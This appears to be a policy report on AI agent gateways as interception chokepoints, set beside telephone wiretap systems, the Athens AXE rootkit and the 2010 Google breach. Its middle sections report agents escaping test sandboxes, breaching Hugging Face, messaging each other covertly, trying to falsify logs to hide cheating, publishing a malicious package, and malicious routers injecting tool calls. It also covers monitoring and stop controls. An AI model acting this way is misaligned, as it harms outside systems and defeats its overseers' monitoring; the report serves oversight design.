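# Risks of Building Interception Chokepoints into AI Agent Infrastructure

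## How wiretap systems and AI gateways work

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop and uses tools, such as a command line or a database, to carry out a task. The model usually runs on its provider's computers, and the agent's software reaches it over the internet. Many agents connect through a gateway, a service between an agent and its models or tools that handles their traffic in readable form. Businesses use gateways to keep track of keys and bills, switch between models, and watch what agents do and stop them if necessary. Whoever controls a gateway can also read, record, block, rewrite or reroute everything the agent sends and receives through it.

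Telephone companies have had a comparable arrangement for decades. Many countries require them to run lawful-intercept systems, equipment built into a network so that authorised officials can tap chosen users. The wrong people have sometimes gained control of these systems. In 2024, the Chinese state-backed hackers known as Salt Typhoon were possibly inside the wiretap-request systems of large US carriers for months, according to Nextgov's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say*. The general word for such a loss of control is capture. It covers hijack, where an unauthorised outsider uses the interception function; insider abuse, where an authorised person or body uses it for a forbidden purpose; compelled use, where a government or court orders the operator (whoever runs the system day to day) to use it; and any widening of purpose beyond what users were told.

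The history of telephone wiretapping applies to AI gateways only to the extent that wiretap systems and gateways work alike. Both sit in the middle of other people's traffic, but they differ in what they can do from there.

### One telephone tap, from warrant to delivery

*Lawful Interception (LI); Lawful Interception Architecture* (2025), a specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), describes how police usually arrange to listen to a suspect's calls, though national law changes the details. The police agency asks a court, or another body with that authority, for a lawful authorisation such as a warrant. The warrant can specify the target, the period, and which kinds of information the agency may receive. The agency passes it to the phone company, which works out what to look for on its network. A warrant may describe the target by a street address or a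 service, but the company's equipment has to match a particular subscriber identity.

The company then enters the tap into its administration function, which controls the rest of the system. Each tap needs the target's identity, the agency addresses that will receive the results, the security details for those addresses, and somewhere to send alarms. The administration function sends instructions to the relevant network equipment, which waits for the target to make or receive a call.

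To intercept a call, a network element on its path detects the target and copies the call. *Lawful Interception in mobile networks* (Rizzo, 2022) describes this process under the standards for 2G to 5G networks, where the copying element is called a "point of interception". One warrant may require several of these points, and some start copying only when a separate triggering function detects the target's activity. The content of the call and the data about it, such as who called whom and when, travel separately to the mediation and delivery functions, which package them and send them to the monitoring facility of every agency entitled to them. The target's call goes through as normal.

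The tap ends when the agency asks or the authorisation runs out. The company then turns off copying on its equipment and informs the agency.

Much of the ETSI design concerns secrecy. Several agencies can tap the same person at once under different warrants, and the system must keep each from detecting the others. The administration function therefore has to hold a list of every target and every agency, and anyone who gained control of it could read the list and add to it. To limit this risk, the specification splits the system into "trust domains", groups of functions with their own administrators and access rules, so that a break-in at one does not give access to the others. Full separation is expensive in equipment and staff, according to the specification, which lets companies merge domains if they first analyse the risk and add other protections.

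Taps of this kind are rare and costly. Federal and state judges authorised 1,735 in 2025, down from 4,148 in 2015, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. An original order lasts at most 30 days, though judges can extend it, and the average tap ran for 47 days and cost $92,963. An AI gateway, by contrast, routinely handles every request from every user, so reading one more person's traffic costs its operator almost nothing.

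### What CALEA requires

In the United States, the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) of 1994 requires telecommunications carriers to build wiretapping capability into their networks. Before digital networks, a wiretapper needed only to find the copper wires running into a caller's home, as the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit recalled in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Congress passed CALEA because digital signals were much harder to intercept. The power to wiretap comes from older statutes, chiefly a 1968 crime-control act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and CALEA did not widen it.

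Under section 103 of the Act, a carrier must be able to do the following when the government presents a court order or other lawful authorisation:

- isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, to the exclusion of everyone else's;
- isolate the call-identifying information that is reasonably available to the carrier, such as the origin and destination of each call;
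- deliver both in a format that the government can transmit to a place away from the carrier's premises;
- do all this unobtrusively, with a minimum of interference to the subscriber's service, while protecting both the privacy of other people's communications and the secrecy of the tap.

Under Section 105, a tap inside the carrier's switching premises may start only with lawful authorisation and "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier". On paper, the police cannot turn on a tap by themselves. According to guidance from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, carriers may build the tapping equipment, buy it or hire a third party to run it, but they stay responsible for it and must file their security plans with the FCC.

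The extent of the security that section 105 requires has been disputed. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the section obliges carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception, with measures such as multifactor authentication and prompt patching. It reversed itself that November. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) holds that the statute concerns lawful wiretaps in one part of the network and gives no basis for rules about how carriers manage the rest. So US law requires the interception capability and controls on activating it, but the security of the surrounding network depends mostly on other rules and on what carriers agree to do.

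CALEA also has limits that matter for the comparison with AI. Officials may not dictate a specific design, and the Act does not cover private networks. A carrier does not have to decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. This last limit now has large practical effects. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, state and federal officials encountered encryption in 525 of the taps reported for 2025 and could not read the messages in 486 of those.

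The Act also exempts "information services", which include services for storing, transforming and processing information over a telecommunications link. This exemption became a problem when telephone calls and messages moved to the internet. In 2004 the Department of Justice, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to bring internet services under CALEA, and it largely agreed. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) extended the duties to broadband companies that run their own transmission facilities and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. It gave them 18 months from November 14, 2005 to comply.

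The FCC extended CALEA to broadband through a clause that lets it treat a company as a carrier if the company's service switches or transmits communications, the service replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service", and covering it is in the public interest. The FCC interpreted "substantial portion" by function. In 1994 people dialled up the internet over the telephone line, so broadband counted as replacing one of the line's functions, however few people had it. On this reading, CALEA covers sending an email but not storing it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule 2–1 in June 2006, with Judge Harry Edwards arguing in dissent that broadband was itself an information service. Under the ruling, the Act covers the facilities that connect the private networks of universities and libraries to the public internet, but not the private networks themselves.

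An AI gateway looks much more like an information service than a telephone line, but the 2005 extension shows that a duty to build interception points can spread, without a new vote in Congress, to a technology its drafters had hardly considered.

### One request from a coding agent

Coding agents, which work on a programmer's files, are the clearest example because they do the most on the user's own computer. When a developer types "fix the failing build", the agent's software combines this with its standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends it all to the model as a prompt. The model replies with some explanatory text and, usually, a tool call, which is a structured instruction that the agent's software executes. In an example from *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the tool call is a command to install lodash, a common JavaScript package.

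The agent's software runs the command on the developer's machine, collects the output, and sends it to the model in a new request, usually along with the earlier conversation. The model reads the result and asks for the next step, and the loop continues until the model stops asking for tools. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a trace of these rounds, each with a model's output, a tool call, a command's result and a change to the project.

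The model only sends text, which the agent's software turns into actions on the computer with the developer's own authority. A person could check each command before it runs, but according to Fu and colleagues, most users let their coding agents act without step-by-step approval because approving everything takes away much of the benefit. In that mode, anything formatted as a valid tool call will probably run.

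The agent's software and the provider normally communicate over a session encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects online banking. Anyone on the line between them, such as an internet carrier or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, gets only scrambled data. But TLS protects traffic only between the two ends of a connection, and a gateway changes where those ends are. The developer, or the developer's employer, replaces the provider's address in the agent's settings with the gateway's. The agent then sets up its encrypted session with the gateway, which sets up another with the provider.

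Xie and colleagues describe how a gateway that passes requests on to providers, which they call a "router", handles each request. The gateway checks the credential it issued to the user, picks a provider account from a pool it manages, attaches that account's credential, and forwards the request. As the reply streams back, the gateway relays it and records the number of tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. The user's connection to the gateway and the gateway's connection to the provider are both properly encrypted, but the request and reply are in plain text inside the gateway.

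The gateway handles more than the developer's questions. An agent also sends the model the contents of files it has opened and the output of commands it has run, which can include source code, error messages, internal documents, passwords and access keys. The model's replies, including tool calls, pass through the gateway too. The gateway can read all of this without breaking any encryption because it is a legitimate endpoint of both encrypted sessions, one with the agent and one with the provider. The agent cannot verify that the reply it receives is the one the provider sent.

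A CALEA tap on the same developer's broadband line would produce almost none of this. The carrier would copy TLS traffic that it has no key for and no duty to decrypt, so the police would learn only which computers were communicating, when, and roughly how much data they sent. A gateway's operator can read the traffic itself, unless it has confined the decrypted data to an attested enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

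A gateway can also sit between an agent and its tools, such as a company database or an email account. It works on the same principle there, but handles only traffic to and from the tools connected through it.

### Five places for a gateway

| Location | Who runs it | Why the traffic goes there |
|---|---|---|
| The user's machine | The user, with software that someone else usually writes and updates | The agent's settings point to a program on the same computer |
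| The employer's network | The employer's IT or security staff | Company policy, company keys, sometimes a firewall that stops direct connections |
| A reseller of many models | The reseller | The user has an account with the reseller and uses its key |
| A cloud platform | A cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sells access to other companies' models along with its own | The customer buys model access through an existing cloud account |
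| The provider's own front door | The provider | Every request to a model on the provider's computers has to enter there |

The same software can run in several of these places. LiteLLM, an open-source program that Fu and colleagues call the dominant router, can run on a laptop or serve a whole company. Its package on Docker Hub, a software library, has been downloaded more than 240 million times. OpenRouter, by contrast, resells access to over 400 models from more than 60 providers through its own service. One request can also pass through several gateways in a row, such as an employer's, then a cloud platform's, then a provider's. The traffic becomes readable again at each gateway, and the user may know about only the nearest one.

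### Interception and chokepoints

In this report, interception means reading or altering traffic between two parties at a point neither of them controls. This is broader than the usual legal and technical meanings. US law defines "intercept" as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition—"Intercept"*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, interprets this as requiring acquisition at the time of the communication, so reading stored messages a day later would not count.

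The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took another approach when it declined to build wiretapping features into them. The IETF (2000) defines wiretapping as the delivery to a third party of information passing between other parties, when four conditions hold: the sender does not know about the third party; the recipients do not know about the delivery; the sender would normally expect only the recipients, or people obliged to keep the information confidential, to see it; and the third party is deliberately targeting the sender or the recipient. The definition applies whether the delivery happens live or afterwards.

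Most AI gateways do not meet that test in daily use. The test requires that the sender not know, which rules out an employer that tells its staff about the gateway, and a reseller that processes all its customers' requests alike targets nobody. But the IETF adds that random monitoring counts as wiretapping once someone filters the results to pick out a smaller group. A gateway that stores everything can therefore become a wiretap much later, without any change to the machine, when somebody searches the store for one person without telling them. The broader word suits gateways better because it describes their position, which exists before anyone misuses it.

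Ordinary logging differs from interception in who keeps the record. When the agent's software saves its session history, or a provider records how many tokens it has billed, one of the two parties is recording its own traffic. A reseller's gateway can collect the same information at a point that neither party controls. However, the IETF counts even a telephone company's accounting records as a form of wiretapping when they are used to trace calls, because callers expect the company to keep them confidential.

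Read strictly, this definition excludes the locations at the two ends of the table. A gateway that users run on their own machines is under one party's control, and a provider that reads requests as they arrive is reading messages addressed to it. An employer's gateway is harder to classify. It intercepts traffic if the employee counts as the party to the exchange, but not if the company does. The comparison still includes all five locations because an intruder, or a government issuing an order, would gain much the same abilities at any of them.

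A chokepoint is a point that traffic cannot practically avoid, so whoever controls it has power over all of that traffic. Many gateways are not chokepoints. According to Xie and colleagues, an unmodified agent can switch providers by changing only the address it sends requests to, and a developer with a separate provider account can leave a reseller just as easily. Such a gateway may do harm while it is in use, but its users can replace it.

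A relay can become a chokepoint if it holds the only keys to the provider's service, if a firewall blocks every other route, or if a contract or law requires its use. The telephone exchange was a chokepoint almost by nature, since all of a subscriber's calls ran through it. CALEA put the same duties on every carrier, so subscribers could not avoid them by switching. A provider's entry point is a chokepoint for any model that only that provider runs. It is much less of one for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run the files, and several companies may offer the same model. Fu and colleagues report that open-weight models have made up nearly 30% of usage on OpenRouter in some weeks.

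Copies of LiteLLM run under many separate operators, none of whom controls the others' traffic, so its popularity alone does not create a chokepoint. But the copies all come from the same supplier, and a bad update could reach a great many of them at once.

### Four powers

A gateway's position gives its operator four separate powers.

Reading means inspecting traffic as it passes. Users cannot detect it, and a gateway must do at least some of it to work.

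Recording a request means keeping a copy of it. A gateway can check a request for leaked passwords and discard it a moment later without recording it. If the gateway does keep a copy, a thief can steal it or a court can demand it years later, for reasons nobody anticipated at the time of the conversation.

The operator can block an agent's activity by rejecting a request, holding back a tool call or cancelling the agent's key so that it can no longer reach its model. The operator can block a single dangerous command to prevent damage, or block every request to stop the agent from working.

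Rerouting sends a request to a different model or destination from the one the user chose, while rewriting changes the contents of a request or reply. Fu and colleagues represent the provider's reply as a pair, *r* = ⟨*r*ᵗˣᵗ, *r*ᵃᶜᵗ⟩, where *r*ᵗˣᵗ is the explanation the developer reads and *r*ᵃᶜᵗ is the set of tool calls the agent executes. The gateway delivers *r̃* = ρ(*q*, *h*, *r*), where *q* is the request, *h* is the conversation so far, and ρ is whatever the gateway does. A faithful relay delivers *r* unchanged, but a dishonest one can alter *r*ᵃᶜᵗ and leave *r*ᵗˣᵗ alone, so that the developer reads a sensible explanation while the agent installs a different package.

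A classic wiretap can do little more than read and record. The IETF divides wiretapping into capture, filtering and delivery, none of which changes the original message. In ETSI's high-level design, the interfaces carry instructions to the copying equipment and copies away from it, with no path for putting an altered call back on the line. Blocking a suspect's calls would defeat the purpose because it could alert them to the tap, and CALEA calls for minimal interference with the subscriber's service.

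The victim of a wiretap loses privacy, sometimes with terrible results, but the people on the line still hear each other's actual words and decide for themselves what to do. An AI agent executes what it receives, so if a gateway changes one command, the developer's computer may run it within seconds. Some operators have already tried this. Fu and colleagues report that a 2026 survey of 428 routers by Liu and colleagues found nine that inserted malicious tool calls.

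## Why builders want one point that watches and stops agents

Despite these dangers, companies install gateways, usually to solve ordinary problems with billing and key management. A provider charges each request to the owner of the key used to make it. If hundreds of programmers share one key, the company cannot tell who spent what, and a single leak means replacing the key everywhere. With a gateway, the company can keep the provider's key in one place and give each person or agent a separate credential that it can cancel without affecting the others. The gateway can also refuse requests from an account that has used up its budget, which limits how much an agent stuck in a loop can spend overnight.

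Companies also use gateways to check outgoing requests for passwords, customer records and trade secrets. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, reported that several executives and investors, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, were worried about how much AI labs get from their business customers. Regulated businesses also need records. A bank, for example, may have to show which employee's agent opened a customer's file. Microsoft's *Empowering our employees with generative AI while keeping the company secure* describes mandatory audit logs that record which models its staff used, which resources the models accessed, and how sensitive the data was.

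The safety argument for central monitoring is more ambitious. It has four premises:

- agents can do serious harm;
- some of that harm shows only across many requests or accounts;
- someone must be able to stop an agent in the middle of a task;
- a shared point does all this more reliably than each user's own software.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal package server called Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and left notes for one another on the server. Many of the agents were stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in their notes were among the 198, out of 898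 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents looked for answers on other companies' computers.

Their main victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and used them together with flaws in the company's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

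The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so they reached these systems without breaking out of anything. They mostly took what they found to be part of the exercise. One model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

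To measure raw ability, both companies had turned off the safeguards they use for customers. The incidents show that agents can break into well-defended systems without anyone asking them to, but they are poor evidence of how often customers' agents do so.

### Harm spread over many requests

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation by what it describes as a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group's software split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators said they worked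 for security firms doing defensive tests. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

Anthropic attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack. The traffic also showed how little of the work people were doing. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, and far more data went into the model than text came out, which meant that Claude was sifting stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic could connect the attacks because they all used its service, whereas each victim could at best have seen the attack on its own network.

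*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives a more ordinary example. People seeking remote jobs under false identities asked a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, one harmless request at a time. To catch them, the company serving the model had to compare the histories of many users. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that does this. Splitting a hacking task across several accounts let attackers take more than twice as many actions before detection. The new monitor caught such attacks 30% earlier than standard ones did and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic, though attackers can still do damage before they are detected.

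### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

In October 2026, Nadella argued for a stop control, saying companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*: "We need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it." The controls on what a model can reach and do would sit outside the model, and an authorised person could always pause it or shut it down mid-task. He reasons that nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights the way an engineer can trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code. A company therefore cannot rule out in advance that a model is compromised.

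OpenAI had a chance to use such a brake on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, when a security tool detected an agent probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also building tools to halt every test of a given type at once.

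OpenAI paused another unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). SecurityWeek reported a fourth incident at Anthropic in which a spending limit stopped the model by accident, since the session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget.

Cutting an agent off from its model stops further instructions but does not remove what the agent has left behind. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents had installed a program that checked for new commands every five seconds. At OpenAI, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disable 311 storage areas used for messages. Agents running a different model had already found signing keys left over from the earlier break-in and used them to regain administrator access.

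### The case for a shared point

The best reason to centralize these controls is that the suspect often controls the software at the user's end. The spies of 2025 were unlikely to install a monitor on their own machines. Agents can also interfere with monitoring. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to erase or falsify their logs to hide cheating from the automatic grader, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately received. Two agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox and could have tampered with any monitor running there.

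Central controls can also close gaps in coverage. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but the monitors did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes several systems outside the agent to make such control possible. An "oversight layer" would detect when an agent needs outside intervention and let someone supply information or reject an action. A manager could use it to review individual employees' agents. Agent IDs would connect helper agents to the agent that created them, so that investigators could follow a task split into pieces. "Agent channels" would separate agents' traffic from everyone else's. If a malicious prompt began spreading from agent to agent, an online service could close the agent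 channel and keep serving people.

Microsoft argues that a company needs to fully observe and manage all its agents so that it can enforce controls centrally. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring, but can also record their own activities in detail.

OpenAI's experience also supports the opposite conclusion, because a central control is more reliable than scattered ones only while the right people control it. Artifactory was a shared control point that let sandboxes get software without contacting the internet directly, and many sandboxes used the same credential for it. After agents took it over, they used it to pass messages and relay traffic. One agent also made it store a substitute under the name of a trusted program image, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the substitute.

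### Which powers the argument needs

The four premises do not justify all the powers a gateway has. Some jobs require the operator to read messages, but others need only metadata, such as the account, time and token count.

| Job | Information needed | Power over traffic needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the provider's key | The user's credential | Replace the credential, leave the message alone |
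| Enforcing a budget | Token counts for each account | Refuse requests |
| Checking for leaks | Content of outgoing requests | Block, or rewrite to mask the secret |
| Keeping records | Metadata, and content if a regulator requires it | None |
| Finding an attack spread over accounts | Metadata for speed and volume, usually content for purpose | None until someone decides to act |
| Blocking one dangerous command | Content of the model's reply | Hold back that tool call |
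| Stopping an agent altogether | Which agent or account to stop | Refuse all its requests or cancel its credentials |

Leak checks are the only job in the table that gives a reason to rewrite a message, and even there the gateway could reject the request and ask the user to remove the secret. None of these jobs requires changing a model's reply. Some safety classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous requests, reroute a request to another model without rewriting any messages.

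Stopping agents does not require intercepting their traffic. A stop switch only ends or suspends an agent's activity, whereas an interception function lets its controller read or alter the traffic. The two often come in the same product, but a company can have a stop switch without interception, because the provider can cancel a key or an administrator can shut down the machine on which the agent runs. Losing control of them also causes different harms. If someone stole a stop switch and halted a hospital's agents at a dangerous moment, the staff would notice, but someone who stole an interception function could read the hospital's records for months undetected.

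A stop switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it, and the case for reading content is stronger here. OpenAI was alerted by metadata on 27 June, but only an investigation of what the agents were doing could show why the alert mattered. In the espionage case, request rates could expose an automated operation, but Anthropic had to know who the victims were to warn them. Anthropic found the three incidents in July 2026 because it had kept full transcripts, some from April, and could search them.

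However, those transcripts came from Anthropic's own tests, and the traffic that OpenAI wishes it had watched came from OpenAI's own tests. A lab that reads its own agents' work isn't intercepting anyone else's traffic. The agent escapes are therefore strong evidence that whoever runs an agent should watch it closely, but much weaker evidence that an outside company should read other people's traffic. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and discusses the issues they raise about privacy and the concentration of power.

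An ordinary gateway decrypts every request, so a company that only wants to limit spending and cut off access still installs a system that can read all its requests. The company could avoid this if the provider issued each employee a separate key with its own spending limit and let the company cancel any key.

### Monitoring at the user's end or in the tools

An agent's own software can check a command just before running it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines tool calls that require elevated permissions, then blocks a risky one or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the Hugging Face incident. This kind of check protects an honest user from a misbehaving agent without routing the agent's actions through another company, but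 it does little against a user who wants the agent to misbehave.

Tools can have their own safeguards, which work regardless of who runs the agent. A database can let an agent read data but not delete it, and a bank can hold a suspicious payment. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. PyPI's security systems removed Claude's malicious package automatically. But weakly defended targets benefit most when someone also monitors the agent's side. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's review had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

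Chan and colleagues suggest tools such as "rollbacks" that undo an agent's actions and a system through which people and other agents can report incidents. Reports matter most for agents that people run entirely on their own computers, because no intermediary can monitor those agents.

Attacks that are spread across accounts remain the hardest to catch without a central view. The provider already has that view for its own models, since it receives every request to them. An attacker can still divide the work between a provider's strong model and a weaker one on a private computer, or among several providers. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the spies' use of Claude. An intermediary whose gateway carried traffic to many providers could see more, which is the best safety argument for letting it read content. But no intermediary's gateway helped discover either the spying, which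 Anthropic caught as the provider, or the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which Hugging Face first reported as the target.

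## Wiretap systems taken over by outsiders

The case for central monitoring rests on the assumption that the right people keep control of the monitoring point. Four incidents help test that assumption for wiretap systems: the tapping of the Greek government's phones in 2004 and 2005, the break-in at Google that became public in 2010, Salt Typhoon's campaign against US carriers, and a breach at the FBI in 2026. The intruders got quite different things in these incidents.

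### What counts as a hijack

In a hijack, an outsider who was never authorised to use an interception system makes it deliver other people's communications. A hacker who breaks into a carrier's network and steals billing records has not hijacked the wiretap system housed there, even if the records reveal a great deal about who calls whom. Copying the list of people under surveillance comes closer and may do serious damage, but it isn't a hijack either, because the hacker still hasn't tapped anybody.

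If the network had no wiretap system, the theft of billing records would still have happened. The theft of a target list would not have, but a carrier can protect a list without giving up the ability to tap. The built-in tapping function itself does the harm only when someone hijacks it.

The word "outsider" can also be hard to apply. A phone company technician who taps a former partner through the company's system commits insider abuse, but an outside group may have had a technician's help, as some people suspect happened in the Greek case.

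### Athens, 2004 to 2005

*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the Greek case from technical manuals, interviews and hundreds of pages of testimony to a parliamentary committee. The phone company was Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, which used AXE exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson.

A lawful tap on an AXE exchange uses two pieces of software. The remote-control equipment subsystem (RES) copies the target's calls and sends the copies to the police. Phone company staff use the interception management system (IMS) to request a tap after they receive a warrant. The IMS keeps a list of requested taps and the RES keeps a list of running taps, so an audit can find a tap that nobody requested by comparing the lists.

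Ericsson sold the IMS, the program for ordering taps, as an optional extra, and Vodafone had not bought it. But an upgrade in early 2003 installed the RES, which carries out the taps, on Vodafone's exchanges anyway, as Ericsson explained in an accompanying letter. The exchanges could now tap phones, but Vodafone had no list of approved taps to check against. Greece's decree on interception procedures took effect only on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the removal of the illegal taps.

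The intruders began in June 2004 by setting up accounts for the first of 14 mobile phones that would receive the copied calls. Between 4 and 10 August they installed their software on three exchanges, and by 11 August, two days before the Athens Olympics opened, they had loaded the numbers to tap.

The intruders had to operate the RES without the IMS to start a tap, and they did so through the exchange's ordinary repair mechanism. Stopping an exchange would cut off calls, including emergency calls, so Ericsson had designed the AXE to accept changes while running. Its software consisted of about 1,760 blocks, each with a small spare area for corrections. A technician could change a block by replacing one of its instructions with a jump to new instructions in the spare area. The intruders altered 29 blocks this way. Investigators later estimated that the added code was equivalent to about 6,500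 lines.

From then on, whenever a tapped phone made or received a call, the exchange opened the same kind of connection it would for a lawful tap, but sent the copy of the call to one of the intruders' "shadow" phones instead of the police. It also texted that phone the location and other details of the call. Vodafone encrypted calls on the radio link between a handset and the nearest base station, but not in the core of the network.

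The software also hid itself. It stored the tapped numbers in a part of memory hidden from the rest of the exchange, and it altered the command that lists active blocks to leave out the blocks involved in tapping. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that it also falsified the checksums, codes that technicians use to verify that nobody has changed a block. When the intruders wanted to issue new commands, they typed a harmless command followed by six spaces. This turned off the exchange's transaction log and the alarm that should have gone off when the log stopped. Security experts call such software a rootkit, and the two researchers knew of no earlier one on a telephone exchange.

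The intruders' list of about 100 phones included those of Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior military officers, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unclear how many calls the intruders listened to.

The intrusion was discovered after the intruders updated their software on 24 January 2005 and a bug in the update stopped some text messages from getting through. The exchange automatically reported the failure, and Vodafone, which took the problem for a technical fault, asked Ericsson to investigate. AXE exchanges regularly save copies of all their programs and data. In these copies Ericsson's engineers found two areas full of phone numbers, and then the code that used them. They told Vodafone on 4 March. No audit or security alarm had detected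 the tapping, which had gone on for more than five months.

### How Vodafone lost the evidence

Vodafone's technicians isolated the rogue software on 7 March, and the next day the chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it, later saying that the company had to react immediately. If Vodafone had left the software running and called the police, investigators might have located the shadow phones from their radio signals. Prevelakis and Spinellis think the shutdown almost certainly warned the intruders. But in their timeline the shadow phones made no more calls after 4 March, the day Ericsson reported its discovery, so the intruders may have found out earlier.

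Much of the other evidence disappeared through routine housekeeping:

- The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days, because billing data needed the disk space.
- In July 2005, with the investigation under way, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to reach the exchange management system. The upgrade erased the access logs and, against company policy, nobody had kept backups.
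- Vodafone destroyed the visitors' book for the time of the faulty update once its six-month retention period ran out. According to an official Greek report, the last person to enter the exchange before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge.

Koronias took the matter to the prime minister's office rather than directly to the police or the Greek communications privacy authority. The authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

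It is still unclear whether insiders helped, partly because of the missing records. Few people could program an AXE exchange, but many of those who could were in Athens, because a local company, Intracom Telecom, had done a large part of Ericsson's AXE development for 15 years. One of the hacked exchanges stood on Intracom's main campus. Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of an inside job. Greek authorities later suspected US intelligence, and in 2015 they issued an arrest warrant for a man they linked to the National Security Agency.

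The Athens case counts as a hijack under any of these theories. Vodafone had not bought the software for ordering taps, so its employees apparently had no authority to use the tapping function, and any employee who helped the intruders would also have been breaking in.

The importance of the dormant function is less certain. Spinellis reports in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that the security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin both took the case as evidence that built-in interception functions invite abuse. The function certainly saved the intruders work, since they only had to switch on and redirect something Ericsson had already built and tested. But people who could rewrite 29 blocks of a running exchange might have been able to write their own tapping function, with more effort and more risk of a bug.

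Buying the IMS would not have made Vodafone safe either. Auditors could have compared its list of approved taps with the taps that were running. However, the intruders had kept their numbers out of the exchange's official registry and falsified its list of active blocks, so a comparison of official lists could still have shown no discrepancy. Ericsson found the intrusion because it used other machines to study saved copies of the exchange's memory that the intruders had not tampered with.

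### Google, 2010

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers had stolen some of its source code and tried to get into the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. Investigators traced the attack to China. Soon afterwards the trade magazine Computerworld quoted an anonymous source saying the hackers had reached a system Google used to comply with search warrants. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, wrote that if the report was accurate, its warnings about building such access into networks had come true.

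The evidence is poor for one of this story's two claims, that the hackers got in through Google's warrant system. Google (2010) said they got in by infecting personal computers with malicious software. The security expert Bruce Schneier had used the rumour in an essay, but he later wrote in *More Details on the Chinese Attack Against Google* (Schneier, 2010) that nobody had confirmed it and that he now doubted it.

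The other claim, that the hackers reached surveillance records once they were inside, has better support. In May 2013 the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Japan Times (2013), cited current and former US officials who said the hackers had gained access to a database with years of information about surveillance targets. According to Wired's *Hackers Who Breached Google in 2010 Accessed Company's Surveillance Database* (2013), the database included classified orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The officials believed the hackers wanted to know which Chinese agents in the United States were under investigation. An agent who learned of an investigation could destroy evidence or leave the country.

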